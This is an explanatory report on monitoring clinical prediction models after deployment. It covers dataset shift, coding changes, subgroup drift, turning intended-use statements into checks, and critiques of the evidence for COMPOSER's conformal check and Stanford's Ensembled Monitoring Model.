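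Other models have performed worse at new sites. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites a model for rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUC fell from 0.91 at the university hospital where researchers developed it to 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients. A Chinese system for diagnosing cataracts was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% in a trial across several hospitals.

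Sometimes the model's outputs reveal such a problem long before the labels do. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography model at two London screening services without letting it affect patients' care. The trial took place in 2023, but they had set the model's threshold using mammograms from 2016. After about two weeks, the model's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They raised the threshold, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Waiting for cancer outcomes would have taken far longer, since the retrospective part of the study needed 39 months of follow-up. But recall rates varied substantially from week to week even without a fault, so a smaller shift would have been hard to see so quickly.

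Using a model for a new purpose is harder to detect than using it in a new place. The software can record that a doctor opened a suicide-risk score, but not whether the doctor used it to arrange extra help or to justify sending the patient home.

### Changes in treatment, testing and coding

When American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, many diagnoses were suddenly recorded more or less often. The supplement cites insurance data on more than 18 million adults, in which one diagnostic category in six changed in frequency by more than 20%. A model that counted old diagnosis codes could therefore have lost information about patients who were just as ill as before.

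Changes in coding can also affect labels. After the US government introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately and the recorded death rate fell, probably because hospitals were coding milder cases. A model that predicts coded sepsis would seem to get worse after such a change, even if it ranked patients as before.

Testing habits matter because a model can learn from a doctor's decision to order a test. Another study in the supplement found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more important to a predictive model than the result. If the hospital later adds such a test to a routine set of orders, healthier patients get it too and their risk scores may rise. A monitor would detect a jump in the number of tests on one date, and probably in the share of normal results. The department that changed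 the orders can distinguish this from a real outbreak more reliably than the monitor can, so that department should warn the model manager in advance. The developer can then decide whether the model needs retraining.

### Changes in patient mix and outcome frequency

During the pandemic, many health services suspended routine cancer screening. Rotalinti and colleagues write that when screening resumed, it found more cancers, and more of them at an advanced stage, so models received data from a different mix of patients. A hospital can detect such a shift within weeks by tracking ages, diagnoses and referrals, but it needs labels to find out whether the shift has harmed a model's performance.

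Even with labels, the result can be ambiguous. Vanderbilt also uses LACE+, a logistic regression model that researchers developed with patients from several Ontario hospitals. It predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Vanderbilt adjusted it to local patients and uses it to judge the quality of care, by comparing actual readmissions with the number the model predicts:

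observed-to-expected ratio = number of readmissions ÷ sum of the predicted risks

Suppose the predicted readmission risks of 1,000 patients add up to 120 and 108 of them return, so the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions is 0.9. The hospital may have prevented 12 readmissions, or the model may have overestimated the risk. Davis and colleagues tracked the actual ratio from January 2018 to March 2022. It varied without a significant trend for two and a half years, and in the last year it may have started to fall. They could not tell whether care had improved or calibration had worsened. Their records also left out readmissions to other hospitals, so a ratio below 1 might partly reflect patients going elsewhere.

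If the ratio falls at every hospital, the model is probably out of date, but if it falls at only one, something has probably changed there. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend maintaining models that measure quality centrally, across as many hospitals as are relevant. Recalibrating such a model at one hospital would bring the ratio back to 1 and erase any evidence that care had improved. A model that guides individual treatment, however, should be recalibrated after the same alert. If better discharge planning has reduced a patient's risk from 12% to 10.8%, the doctor should see 10.8%.

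The ratio can also look fine when the model is wrong. If the model overestimates risk for healthy patients and underestimates it for sick ones, the errors may cancel out.

The ratio fell much more clearly for the veterans' model. Kolla and colleagues had 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans, one per person each December. For the December 2018 scores, the average predicted risk and the actual frequency of hospitalisation or death were both 3.9%, a ratio of 1.0. For the December 2019 scores, the average prediction was still 3.9% but the frequency was 3.1%, a ratio of 0.8, and the ratio was about the same for the 2020 scores. The AUC remained stable throughout, but the model became miscalibrated among the patients it rated most at risk.

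Kolla and colleagues also looked for inputs that might explain the drift. Nineteen had changed markedly between 2016 and 2020, including office visits, telehealth, days in hospital and several laboratory and vital-sign measurements. Most of the change came in the last year. But when they retrained the model without the suspected inputs, its performance drifted just as much. This again points to the outcome becoming rarer as the main cause. They suggest that an outcome's frequency can change because patients avoid hospitals during quarantine, records or diagnostic criteria change, or the patients are different.

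The drift also affected a measure of the quality of care. The Veterans Health Administration tracks the share of high-risk patients who receive palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. This share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among the high-risk patients who received palliative care, the proportion who were alive and had not been hospitalised after 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. These patients look like false positives, but some may have needed palliative care anyway, and the care may have kept some of them out of hospital.

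The study covers one health system. It uses one score a year, so it cannot show seasonal changes or the month when the drift began. It also doesn't measure whether the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changed. The Veterans Health Administration first deployed this version in January 2019, so the earlier results show how the formula would have performed, not what doctors saw.

### Worse performance in one subgroup

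Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on veterans' 2013 operations to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and tested them on each quarter from 2014 to 2023. The full dataset covered 1.7 million operations. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but the decline was larger for Black patients.

The researchers also tried automatic updates, which recalibrated a model whenever its calibration worsened across the whole population. The updates improved the pneumonia model's accuracy for both racial groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them. Accuracy gaps between men and women had also widened. Updating returned the readmission gap almost to its original size and reduced the growth of the mortality gap, but did not narrow the pneumonia gap.

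A monitor needs to track each group's performance as well as the difference between groups, because a gap can narrow when performance worsens for one group. The pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, which made the two groups more alike. An alert that fired only when a gap widened would have missed this.

Small groups take a long time to assess because they produce few cases. Women had about 159,000 of the operations, or 3,700 a quarter nationwide. At the overall pneumonia rate of 2.3%, that would be fewer than 90 pneumonia cases a quarter, with only a handful at a single hospital. Some of the smaller trends could also be due to chance, because the study was exploratory and the researchers tested many combinations of model, group and measure without fully correcting for the number of tests.

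### Data problems or different patients?

A hospital that can't monitor everything may want to know which changes do the most damage. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while their models and thresholds stayed the same. Kopanitsa compared each system's monthly calibration with changes in the patients and in workflow, such as missing inputs and delayed data.

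Calibration was measured by the slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme: high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low. In the last two columns, 0 means no association, and a more negative number means a stronger association with a falling slope.

| System | AUC before deployment → after six months | Calibration slope before → after | Association with missing inputs | Association with demographic change |
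|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 | −0.42 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 | −0.38 | −0.04 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 | −0.24 | −0.03 |
| Outcome risk from CT and MRI scans | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The "after" figures cover all use from the seventh month onwards. Missing inputs were clearly associated with worse calibration in all four systems, but Kopanitsa could not distinguish the association with demographic change from zero. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, the missing data were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. The patients may have been much the same, but the models had less information about them when scoring them.

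Each system contributed at most 24 monthly observations, and two measures that both worsen steadily will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis allowed for a time trend, but its results are still associations. The study also left out systems that had been retrained or given new thresholds, which may have excluded those whose owners had noticed a problem and acted.

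More importantly, the patient population changed little during the study. The frequency of deterioration, for example, stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. With so little variation, the study doesn't show that population changes are harmless. Among the veterans, the outcome became about a fifth less common and the model's predictions got worse.

Missing data are still a sensible first thing to monitor, because they are easy to detect and show up early. Missing inputs were visible as soon as the model ran, while labels took 3 to 14 days to arrive for the sepsis system and 2 to 8 weeks for the outpatient system.

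### Turning an intended-use statement into checks

Developers usually state a model's conditions for use in prose, and somebody has to translate them into rules. Consider an invented sepsis model with this statement:

*The model estimates the risk that an adult on a general ward will develop sepsis in the next six hours. It requires vital signs from the past four hours and blood results from the past day. Nurses should use it to decide whom to assess sooner, before the team suspects sepsis, and never as a reason to withhold antibiotics. It is not for pregnant patients. The hospital tested version 2.1 with an alert threshold of 6%, when 3% of stays involved sepsis.*

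| Condition | Possible check | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Age is 18 or over | Yes |
| General ward | Current ward is on the approved list | Yes, if staff record transfers promptly |
| Recent vital signs and blood results | Each value has a time within the limit, the right unit and a possible size | Yes |
| Version 2.1, threshold 6% | Both match the approved settings | Yes |
| 3% of stays involve sepsis | Monthly frequency stays between 2% and 4% | Yes, after labels arrive |
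| Not pregnant | No pregnancy code or positive test | Partly, because an early pregnancy may not be in the record |
| Team does not yet suspect sepsis | No order for blood cultures, lactate or antibiotics | Only indirectly |
| Used to decide whom to assess sooner | None | No |
| Never used to withhold antibiotics | None | No |

Each check needs three possible results: met, not met and unknown. If a patient's age is missing, the software should not assume that the patient is an adult. Clinicians also need to set the limits, because the statement doesn't specify how far the frequency of sepsis can move from 3% before the model becomes unsafe. The range of 2% to 4% is invented, as is the model.

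The condition about suspicion matters because a model can use clinicians' own judgment as a clue, as Epic's sepsis model probably did. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on about 42.9 million hospitalisations. In that research, models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, performed nearly as well as published models that used full records.

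Yang and colleagues propose using the first documented suspicion or relevant test order as a stand-in for the moment when clinicians recognise a problem. This is imperfect because a doctor may suspect sepsis for an hour before writing anything down, and a hospital that measures lactate routinely will order the test even when nobody suspects sepsis. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with other stand-ins to see whether the result holds. For the last two conditions in the table, the hospital would have to ask nurses how they use the score, or review the records of patients with low scores whose antibiotics were given late.

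PACS-AI shows how a hospital can record conditions and enforce some of them. Every model has a versioned label that lists its intended use, eligible patients, known ways of failing, calibration, overall and subgroup performance, and last revalidation date. A model cannot reach clinicians' screens without a label. A separate file specifies which examinations the model may process.

At the Montreal Heart Institute, PACS-AI created 607 jobs for three heart-imaging models between 6 June and 22 July 2026. It rejected 92 before the models ran, all because the examination lacked the type of coronary image the model needed. The worklist shows the reason when a model hasn't run, so a doctor will not mistake a missing result for a normal one. Kadoury and colleagues report that the platform works in practice, but not whether the labels or rules have prevented any harm to patients.

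The labels need checking too, because an audit found one that listed the wrong type of imaging. A label can also state a limit that the software can't easily enforce. For example, one of the Montreal models estimates how well the right side of the heart is pumping. Its AUC was 0.55, hardly better than chance, in patients whose heart attack came from a blockage in the right coronary artery. A rule that reads the image file's metadata can confirm that the file contains a coronary angiogram, but a cardiologist usually has to look at the angiogram to see which artery is blocked.

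## How can it tell that a model is unreliable for one patient?

Nobody knows the true outcome when a model scores a patient, so an alert about one patient has to rely on indirect evidence. The alerting system can check whether the patient resembles earlier patients for whom the model worked well, as the San Diego sepsis model COMPOSER does, or whether other models give the same answer, as Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model does for brain scans. Researchers have tested both designs, but the headline figures make the checks look better than the evidence supports.

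### How COMPOSER recognises an unfamiliar patient

*Making AI Algorithms Safer*, an explanation by COMPOSER's developers, compares the built-in check to a circuit breaker. A 100-volt appliance can have a label showing the voltage it needs, but a circuit breaker cuts the power if someone plugs the appliance into a 220-volt socket. Similarly, COMPOSER's check withholds the risk score when a patient's data don't suit the model.

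The version that Shashikumar and colleagues tested takes in 40 variables every hour. Hospitals don't measure all of them that often, so the software carries the last value forward and fills any remaining gaps with the average. An old measurement is weaker evidence than a fresh one. The model therefore expresses each value as its distance from the average and shrinks that distance as the value ages, by multiplying it by a weight:

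weight = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α² × hours since measurement ÷ 24)))

A fresh measurement has a weight of 1. The model learns a separate α for each variable. If α is 1, a day-old value has a weight of 0.54, and if α is 2, its weight is 0.04.

An encoder, a small neural network, then condenses all this into a list of 40 numbers. Training adjusts the encoder so that the list keeps the information that helps predict sepsis. The rest of the model treats two patients with similar lists similarly, even if they differ in details that the encoder discarded.

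The check compares the new patient's list with two reference sets from the training data, one of septic cases and one of non-septic cases. To select these cases, the developers limited how much data a case could lack and how wrong the model's prediction for it could be. They tried different limits and kept those that scored best on a measure that penalises missed sepsis more heavily than false alarms. A patient with very little data should look unusual because the reference sets contain few such cases.

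COMPOSER measures how unusual a case is using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A case is unusual if its similarities to the other cases add up to a low total. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so the lists (1, 2) and (10, 20) count as identical. An error that multiplied every number in a patient's list by the same positive amount would therefore not make the patient look more unusual.

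The next step is the conformal test, which converts unusualness into a p-value by ranking the new case among the reference cases. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the general formula for n reference cases:

p = (number of reference cases at least as unusual as the new one + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

If there are 999 reference cases and 9 are at least as unusual as the new patient, p is (9 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.01. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the new patient as a member of the group, so p can never be zero. COMPOSER's formula doesn't add the 1s, so it would give 9 ÷ 999, or about 0.009. The difference hardly matters with a reference set this large.

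COMPOSER runs the test against each reference set and calculates a risk score if p is above 0.05 for at least one of them. Otherwise the result is "indeterminate". Three invented patients show how this works, again with 999 cases in each set:

| Patient | Septic cases at least as unusual | p, septic set | Non-septic cases at least as unusual | p, non-septic set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
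| A | 9 | 0.01 | 120 | 0.121 | Risk score |
| B | 299 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.02 | Risk score |
| C | 9 | 0.01 | 29 | 0.03 | Indeterminate |

Patient B resembles the septic cases more than the non-septic ones, so the case can go on to another small network, which calculates the risk. The resemblance alone does not trigger a sepsis alert.

### What a p-value of 0.01 means

If a patient comes from the same population as the 999 reference cases, the patient is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 by unusualness, so the chance of being among the ten most unusual is 1%. This is true whatever the distribution of the data, and even if the measure of unusualness is a poor one.

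The guarantee limits how often the check rejects familiar patients, but it doesn't ensure that the check catches unfamiliar ones. If the software assigned unusualness at random, a cutoff of 0.05 would still reject only 5% of ordinary patients, but it would also reject only 5% of very unusual ones. Also, p is not the probability that the model is wrong. A patient with p = 0.01 is unusual, but the model may still be right about that patient.

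Bates and colleagues also point out that the guarantee holds only on average over all the reference sets a hospital might have drawn. A hospital's true rejection rate for familiar patients depends on the one set it has. With 999 reference cases and a cutoff of 0.01, that rate will typically be between about 0.7% and 1.3%. With 99 reference cases, about one hospital in seven would have a rate above 2%.

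COMPOSER's actual rejection rates are higher than 5%. Shashikumar and colleagues tested it on six cohorts from intensive care units and emergency departments at UC San Diego Health and Emory University Hospital. The cohorts contained 515,720 patients, though the methods section calls them encounters, so the number of people may be slightly lower. The check rejected roughly 20% of hourly predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it, out of more than six million predictions in total.

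| Setting | Non-septic hours rejected | Septic hours rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

Some of these patients came from the same hospital and the same years as the training data, so the high rates can't all reflect new kinds of patient. The choice of reference cases is a likelier explanation, because the developers picked cases with fairly complete data and good predictions, which ordinary patients often lack. They also trained the encoder on the same data that the reference cases came from, whereas Bates and colleagues keep reference cases out of training. The cutoff of 0.05 is therefore best treated as an adjustable setting, not as a 5% false-alarm rate. "Indeterminate" means that a patient differs from cases the model handled well. This may be more useful to know than whether the patient is rare, but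 it lacks the mathematical guarantee.

Patients without sepsis are more likely to get an indeterminate result. If 3% of hourly predictions are for septic patients, and the system rejects 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it, about 1.2% of indeterminate results are for septic patients, compared with 3.4% of scored predictions. A nurse still can't treat an indeterminate result as reassuring, because the few septic patients who get one receive no sepsis alert.

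Most of them get a score eventually, because COMPOSER runs again every hour and new results may arrive between runs. In the median cohort, only 1.1% of septic patients were indeterminate for every septic hour. But that figure leaves out patients who got even one score, and a patient who waits several hours for a score may also wait longer for antibiotics.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest grouping indeterminate results by how much data is missing and by the risk score the model would have given. A nurse could respond to "too few recent blood results" by asking for a blood test, but it's harder to know how to respond to "this patient is unusual".

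### Did the check reduce false alarms?

Shashikumar and colleagues report that COMPOSER produced 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than baseline models. They compared it with a simple neural network at Emory and with Epic's sepsis model in San Diego. In each pair below, COMPOSER's figure comes first.

| Setting | Compared with | False alarms per patient-hour | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
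| Emory, intensive care | Simple network | 0.043 vs 0.296 | 24.3% vs 23.0% |
| Emory, emergency | Simple network | 0.038 vs 0.172 | 13.4% vs 13.0% |
| San Diego, intensive care | Epic's model | 0.029 vs 0.132 | 35.5% vs 31.2% |
| San Diego, emergency | Epic's model | 0.047 vs 0.05 | 20.8% vs 35.9% |

The last row does not show the large reduction. In San Diego's emergency departments, Epic's model raised false alarms about as often as COMPOSER did, and more of its alerts were correct. It seems to have done this by missing more sepsis, because 3.2% of its negative results were wrong, compared with 0.5% of COMPOSER's.

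In the first row, the 85% drop in false alerts doesn't fit the reported share of correct alerts. Suppose the simple network raises 100 alerts, of which 23 are correct. If COMPOSER removed 85% of the 77 false alerts and kept the correct ones, about 67% of its alerts would be correct, but the reported share is 24%. COMPOSER can't have lost correct alerts at the same rate, since it still caught 79% of septic hours. The two columns probably count alerts in different ways, so a hospital can't count on its nurses seeing 85% fewer false alerts.

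Even if the figures were consistent with each other, they wouldn't isolate the effect of the check. The simple network lacks COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements and its encoder, and Epic's model is a different product. In intensive care, the check rejected about a quarter of the non-septic hours. It could account for most of the improvement if nearly all of those hours would have triggered false alarms, but it accounts for almost none if the model would have given them low scores anyway.

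A better test would run COMPOSER on the same patients with the check switched on and off, and count the false and correct alerts that the check removed. It should also test a version with no check and a higher alert threshold. Raising the threshold also reduces false alerts, so the check is only worth having if it reduces them while losing fewer correct alerts than a higher threshold would.

### The same model with and without a check

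In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) studied an AI system that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies, using the conformal method differently from COMPOSER. Their software compares a biopsy with earlier benign biopsies and with earlier cancers, and keeps every diagnosis it can't rule out. If exactly one diagnosis remains, the system reports it. If both or neither remain, a pathologist decides.

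| Biopsies | Errors without the check | Errors with the check | Sent to a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 794 ordinary biopsies | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| 179 biopsies of atypical tissue | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

This is much better evidence than the COMPOSER comparisons, because the underlying AI is the same in both columns. Among the ordinary biopsies, the check apparently caught 13 errors but also sent 162 correct results for review, or about 12 unnecessary reviews per error caught. For atypical tissue, there were only two or three unnecessary reviews per error. The AI system was of little use for those biopsies, but the check sent most of its results for review.

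Olsson and colleagues chose a confidence level of 99.9%, which should have made errors very rare. That guarantee holds only if new biopsies come from the same population as the reference biopsies. When they trained the system on images from one brand of scanner and tested it on images from another, it made more errors than permitted at every confidence level. The researchers had scanned the same 449 slides on both machines, so the biopsies themselves were not the problem. An ancillary system should be able to handle a change like a new scanner.

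A conformal check can also make a model look more accurate by not giving a single answer for some patients. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* describes a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will die. Without the conformal step, the model was wrong for 34.6% of 4,187 patients. With the step set to allow 10% errors, it was wrong for 10.5%. But for 29.4% of patients it predicted both death and survival, which can't be wrong. Among the 2,958 patients who received a single answer, it was wrong for 438, or 14.8%. In a second group of patients from many hospitals, the overall error rate was 11.8%, but about 19% of single answers were wrong.

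A doctor who sees a single answer will care about the 14.8%, not the 10.5%. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* against using conformal predictions to pick out the more accurate results. Using skin and tissue images, they show that the method becomes unreliable when the images or the frequency of diagnoses change, and that it may be unreliable for a particular diagnosis or group of patients. They also find that it has limited practical value when there are few possible diagnoses, since with two, an uncertain result lists both.

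Olsson and colleagues show that a conformal check can still catch many errors. But a hospital can't infer the accuracy of the remaining predictions from the check's stated confidence level, so it has to measure that accuracy on its own patients.

### Why the fall in sepsis deaths is not evidence for the check

COMPOSER is one of the few clinical models with a study linking its use to fewer deaths. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis who arrived before the alert went live with 1,152 who arrived in the following five months. Of the later patients, 9.5% died in hospital, while a statistical model projected that 11.4% would have died without the alert. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) is a relative fall of 17%, or about 22 deaths avoided.

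The raw death rate fell less, from 10.3% to 9.5%. More than half of the estimated benefit comes from the projection that deaths would otherwise have risen. That rise is plausible because the alert went live in December and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But both emergency departments started using the alert at the same time, so there was no comparison group without it to test the projection. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

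All this concerns the whole alert, which included more than the check for unfamiliar patients. Nurses received training and regular feedback. A team of doctors reviewed the alerts before launch, and the developers adjusted the algorithm in response. After launch, nurses could message a doctor from the alert. Any of these could have saved lives, as could greater attention to sepsis.

No patients had COMPOSER with the check switched off, so the check's own effect is unknown. It may have helped by sparing nurses false alarms, so that they took the remaining alerts seriously. Or it may have done some harm by withholding correct alerts, while the rest of the programme did enough good to outweigh it. To find out, a hospital could randomly assign emergency visits to COMPOSER with or without the check and compare how quickly patients with sepsis received antibiotics.

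### Asking five other models

Fang and colleagues designed the Ensembled Monitoring Model for closed models, so it uses only the scan and the commercial model's final answer ("bleed" or "no bleed").

The five monitoring models are neural networks of varying design and size. Fang and colleagues trained them on a public collection of head scans, of which about 41% showed bleeding. The score is the share of the five that agree with the commercial model:

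agreement = number of monitoring models giving the same answer ÷ 5

There are only six possible scores, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. The researchers worked with radiologists to divide them into three messages:

| Commercial model's answer | Be more confident | No change | Be less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | 0 agree |

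The rule is stricter when the commercial model finds no bleed. Even if four of the five monitoring models find one, the radiologist gets no warning. The researchers chose the thresholds after checking the model's accuracy at each level of agreement, apparently on the same scans they used to test the system, so another hospital might see somewhat worse results.

The preprint's counts for 2,919 scans show how informative agreement is:

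| | Commercial model correct | Commercial model wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |
| All scans | 2,327 | 592 | 20.3% |

The commercial model was about four times as likely to be wrong when at least one monitoring model disagreed. The hospital can check for disagreement without access to the closed model's internal workings. But the monitor could not flag the 138 shared errors described earlier.

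The commercial model missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds and reported 60 that weren't there. In 117 of the missed cases, all five monitoring models also found no bleed, so the system would have advised the radiologist to be more confident in a wrong answer. All five agreed with 964 of the commercial model's negative answers, and 12% of those were wrong. That share is high partly because 45% of the test scans showed a bleed. If only 5% had, the same detection rates would leave fewer than 1% of these answers wrong.

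Agreement depended most on the size of the bleed. In a subset of 281 scans that the researchers annotated in detail, agreement was high for large bleeds and for bleeds in several parts of the brain. When there was no bleed, features that resembled one lowered agreement. Agreement therefore tended to be lower on scans that a radiologist would also find difficult. This makes the warnings plausible, but it also means that agreement gives the most reassurance on the scans where radiologists need the least help.

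### How many errors would the warnings catch?

Fang and colleagues estimated the benefit for three groups of patients, in which 30%, 15% and 5% of scans show a bleed. They assumed that a radiologist would look again at every scan with a "less confident" message and always reach the right answer. The relative gain is the resulting improvement in accuracy over the commercial model alone. A false alarm is a warning about a correct answer.

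These percentages are hard to compare directly because the gains are relative to the accuracy of either the positive or the negative answers, whereas the false-alarm rates behave like shares of all scans. The last two columns convert both into approximate numbers per 1,000 scans.

| Scans with a bleed | Commercial model's answer | Relative gain in accuracy | False-alarm rate | Errors caught per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans |
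|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Bleed | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| 15% | Bleed | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 5 |
| 5% | Bleed | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1 |
| 30% | No bleed | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | No bleed | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | No bleed | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

For example, if 5% of 1,000 scans show a bleed, the commercial model correctly clears about 914 of the other 950. A 0.41% relative gain on those 914 would be about four more correct answers.

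As bleeds become rarer, the warnings become more useful when the commercial model reports a bleed, because more of its positive answers are wrong, and less useful when it reports none. The preprint states that at 15% and 5% prevalence the false alarms on negative answers did not exceed the gains, but its figures for 5% show a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and a gain of 0.41%. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief about the published study, says instead that when bleeds are rare, false alarms on negative answers often outweigh the improvement.

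Whether they outweigh it depends on how much each matters. At 5%, a radiologist would take a second look at about 18 negative scans in every 1,000 and find four missed bleeds. A missed brain bleed can kill, and a second look may take a few minutes. Many radiologists would probably accept that trade, even though 0.41 is less than 1.4.

The errors that the monitor doesn't warn about seem a more serious problem. Judging by the figures, it warned about roughly a fifth of missed bleeds and a third of falsely reported ones at all three frequencies. In the original 2,919 scans, that would be about 100 warnings for 532 missed bleeds. More of these (117) came with advice to be more confident. The remaining 300 or so produced the neutral message, in most cases because at least one monitoring model made the same mistake as the commercial model.

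A hospital could catch more missed bleeds by warning whenever two or three monitoring models disagree with a negative answer, but this would also cause more false alarms. The right threshold may differ between departments. At Stanford, 35% of inpatient scans showed a bleed, compared with 9% of outpatient scans and 6.5% of emergency department scans.

The estimated gains also come from comparing the monitored model with the commercial model alone. In practice, a radiologist reads the scan anyway and might find the bleed without a warning. The real gain could therefore be smaller than the estimates in the table, and smaller still if radiologists sometimes dismiss correct warnings.

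### What each design can and cannot detect

COMPOSER's check examines what goes into a model, while the Ensembled Monitoring Model compares what comes out. This gives them different blind spots.

| Problem | COMPOSER's check | Ensembled Monitoring Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped or missing data | Rejects the case if the error makes it look unusual | Has no check on the data, so warns only if the models react differently |
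| Rare patient about whom the model is right | May reject the case needlessly | Gives no warning if the other models are right too |
| Ordinary-looking patient with an ambiguous condition | Accepts the case | Often shows disagreement |
| Familiar signs with a new cause | Accepts the case if the data look ordinary | Gives no warning if all the models learned the old pattern |
| Important fact missing from the inputs | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
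| Case that misleads every model | Accepts the case if it looks familiar | Shows full agreement and reassures the radiologist |

These entries are based on how the designs work, because nobody seems to have tested both on the same patients. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a language model that COMPOSER's developers have since added for ambiguous cases.

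COVID-19 would have been a good test of COMPOSER's check, but the most recent cohort in the 2021 study ended in February 2020. A patient with the new virus might have had a fever, a fast heart rate and low oxygen, like many patients in the septic reference set. The check could then have accepted the case, and the model could have given a confident but wrong score. The check would have rejected the patient only if the virus also produced a combination of results absent from the reference sets.

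Neither design replaces simple rules based on a model's intended use. For example, pregnancy is not among COMPOSER's 40 variables, so the check could not exclude pregnant patients. Fang and colleagues note in their policy brief that poor image quality, flawed input data or the way software displays an image can undermine a model, and that uncertainty is only one of the things to monitor.

Adding more monitoring models does little about shared errors unless the new ones make different mistakes. In the Stanford study, error detection improved as the number of monitoring models rose from one to four, but on one of the two measures the fifth added little. Fang and colleagues didn't know whether the commercial model had been trained on the same public scans as their own models, which could have made the mistakes more alike. They also monitored an open-source model, and avoided this overlap by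 training it on one half of the public collection and the monitoring models on the other. The results were similar, but any systematic mistakes in the collection's labels could still have affected all six models.

They suggest training future monitors on artificial scans with very faint bleeds or features that resemble bleeding. This might help with known difficulties. The policy brief also reports that the monitor's performance varied by sex, age and race, probably because some groups were under-represented in its training data. If the commercial model's training data has the same gaps, the monitor may be least reliable for the patients whose scans most need a second opinion.

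A hospital could reduce the harm from shared errors by showing radiologists only the warnings, not the advice to be more confident. The 117 missed bleeds with full agreement would still go unflagged, but the monitor would no longer give radiologists a reason to look at those scans less carefully. Without that advice, however, radiologists might take longer on the 1,479 scans where full agreement was justified.

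## How can it notice a change in patients or data before outcomes are known?

A hospital can also use checks on individual patients to detect wider changes, by tracking how often results are "indeterminate" or how often several models agree. But most methods for detecting dataset shift compare a recent group of patients with a reference group, usually the training data or an earlier period when the model worked well. These methods don't need labels, so a hospital can use them as soon as enough new patients have arrived.

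*One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* describes comparing predictions with true outcomes as ideal but impractical. Someone would have to follow each patient through an illness that can last years, and might have to order tests that the patient's care doesn't require. If nobody orders the test, the outcome remains unknown. For example, a patient whose scan looks normal will rarely have a biopsy to confirm it.

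*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a model that scored 300 cases a day while its precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) gradually worsened. An alarm based on outcome labels fired soon after the decline began if the labels arrived at once, and correspondingly later if they took a week. When the labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm never fired before the simulation ended.

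### What a hospital can monitor without labels

| What to monitor | Example of a change | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Input values and missing data | Lactate is missing for 40% of patients instead of 10% | Yes, if the hospital stores the inputs |
| Image metadata | More scans come from a new machine | Yes |
| Internal representations, the lists of numbers into which a model condenses each case | Scans from one machine form a separate cluster | No, but the hospital can condense the images with a different model |
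| Outputs | The average predicted risk rises from 4% to 6% | Yes |

To notice such a change, the hospital first has to store the model's inputs. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a model that ran on an Epic module which did not store inputs by default, so the researchers struggled to find out how the patients had changed. Kadoury and colleagues report that PACS-AI, the imaging platform used in Montreal, logs the inputs, output, time and model version for every case, and how clinicians interacted with the result.

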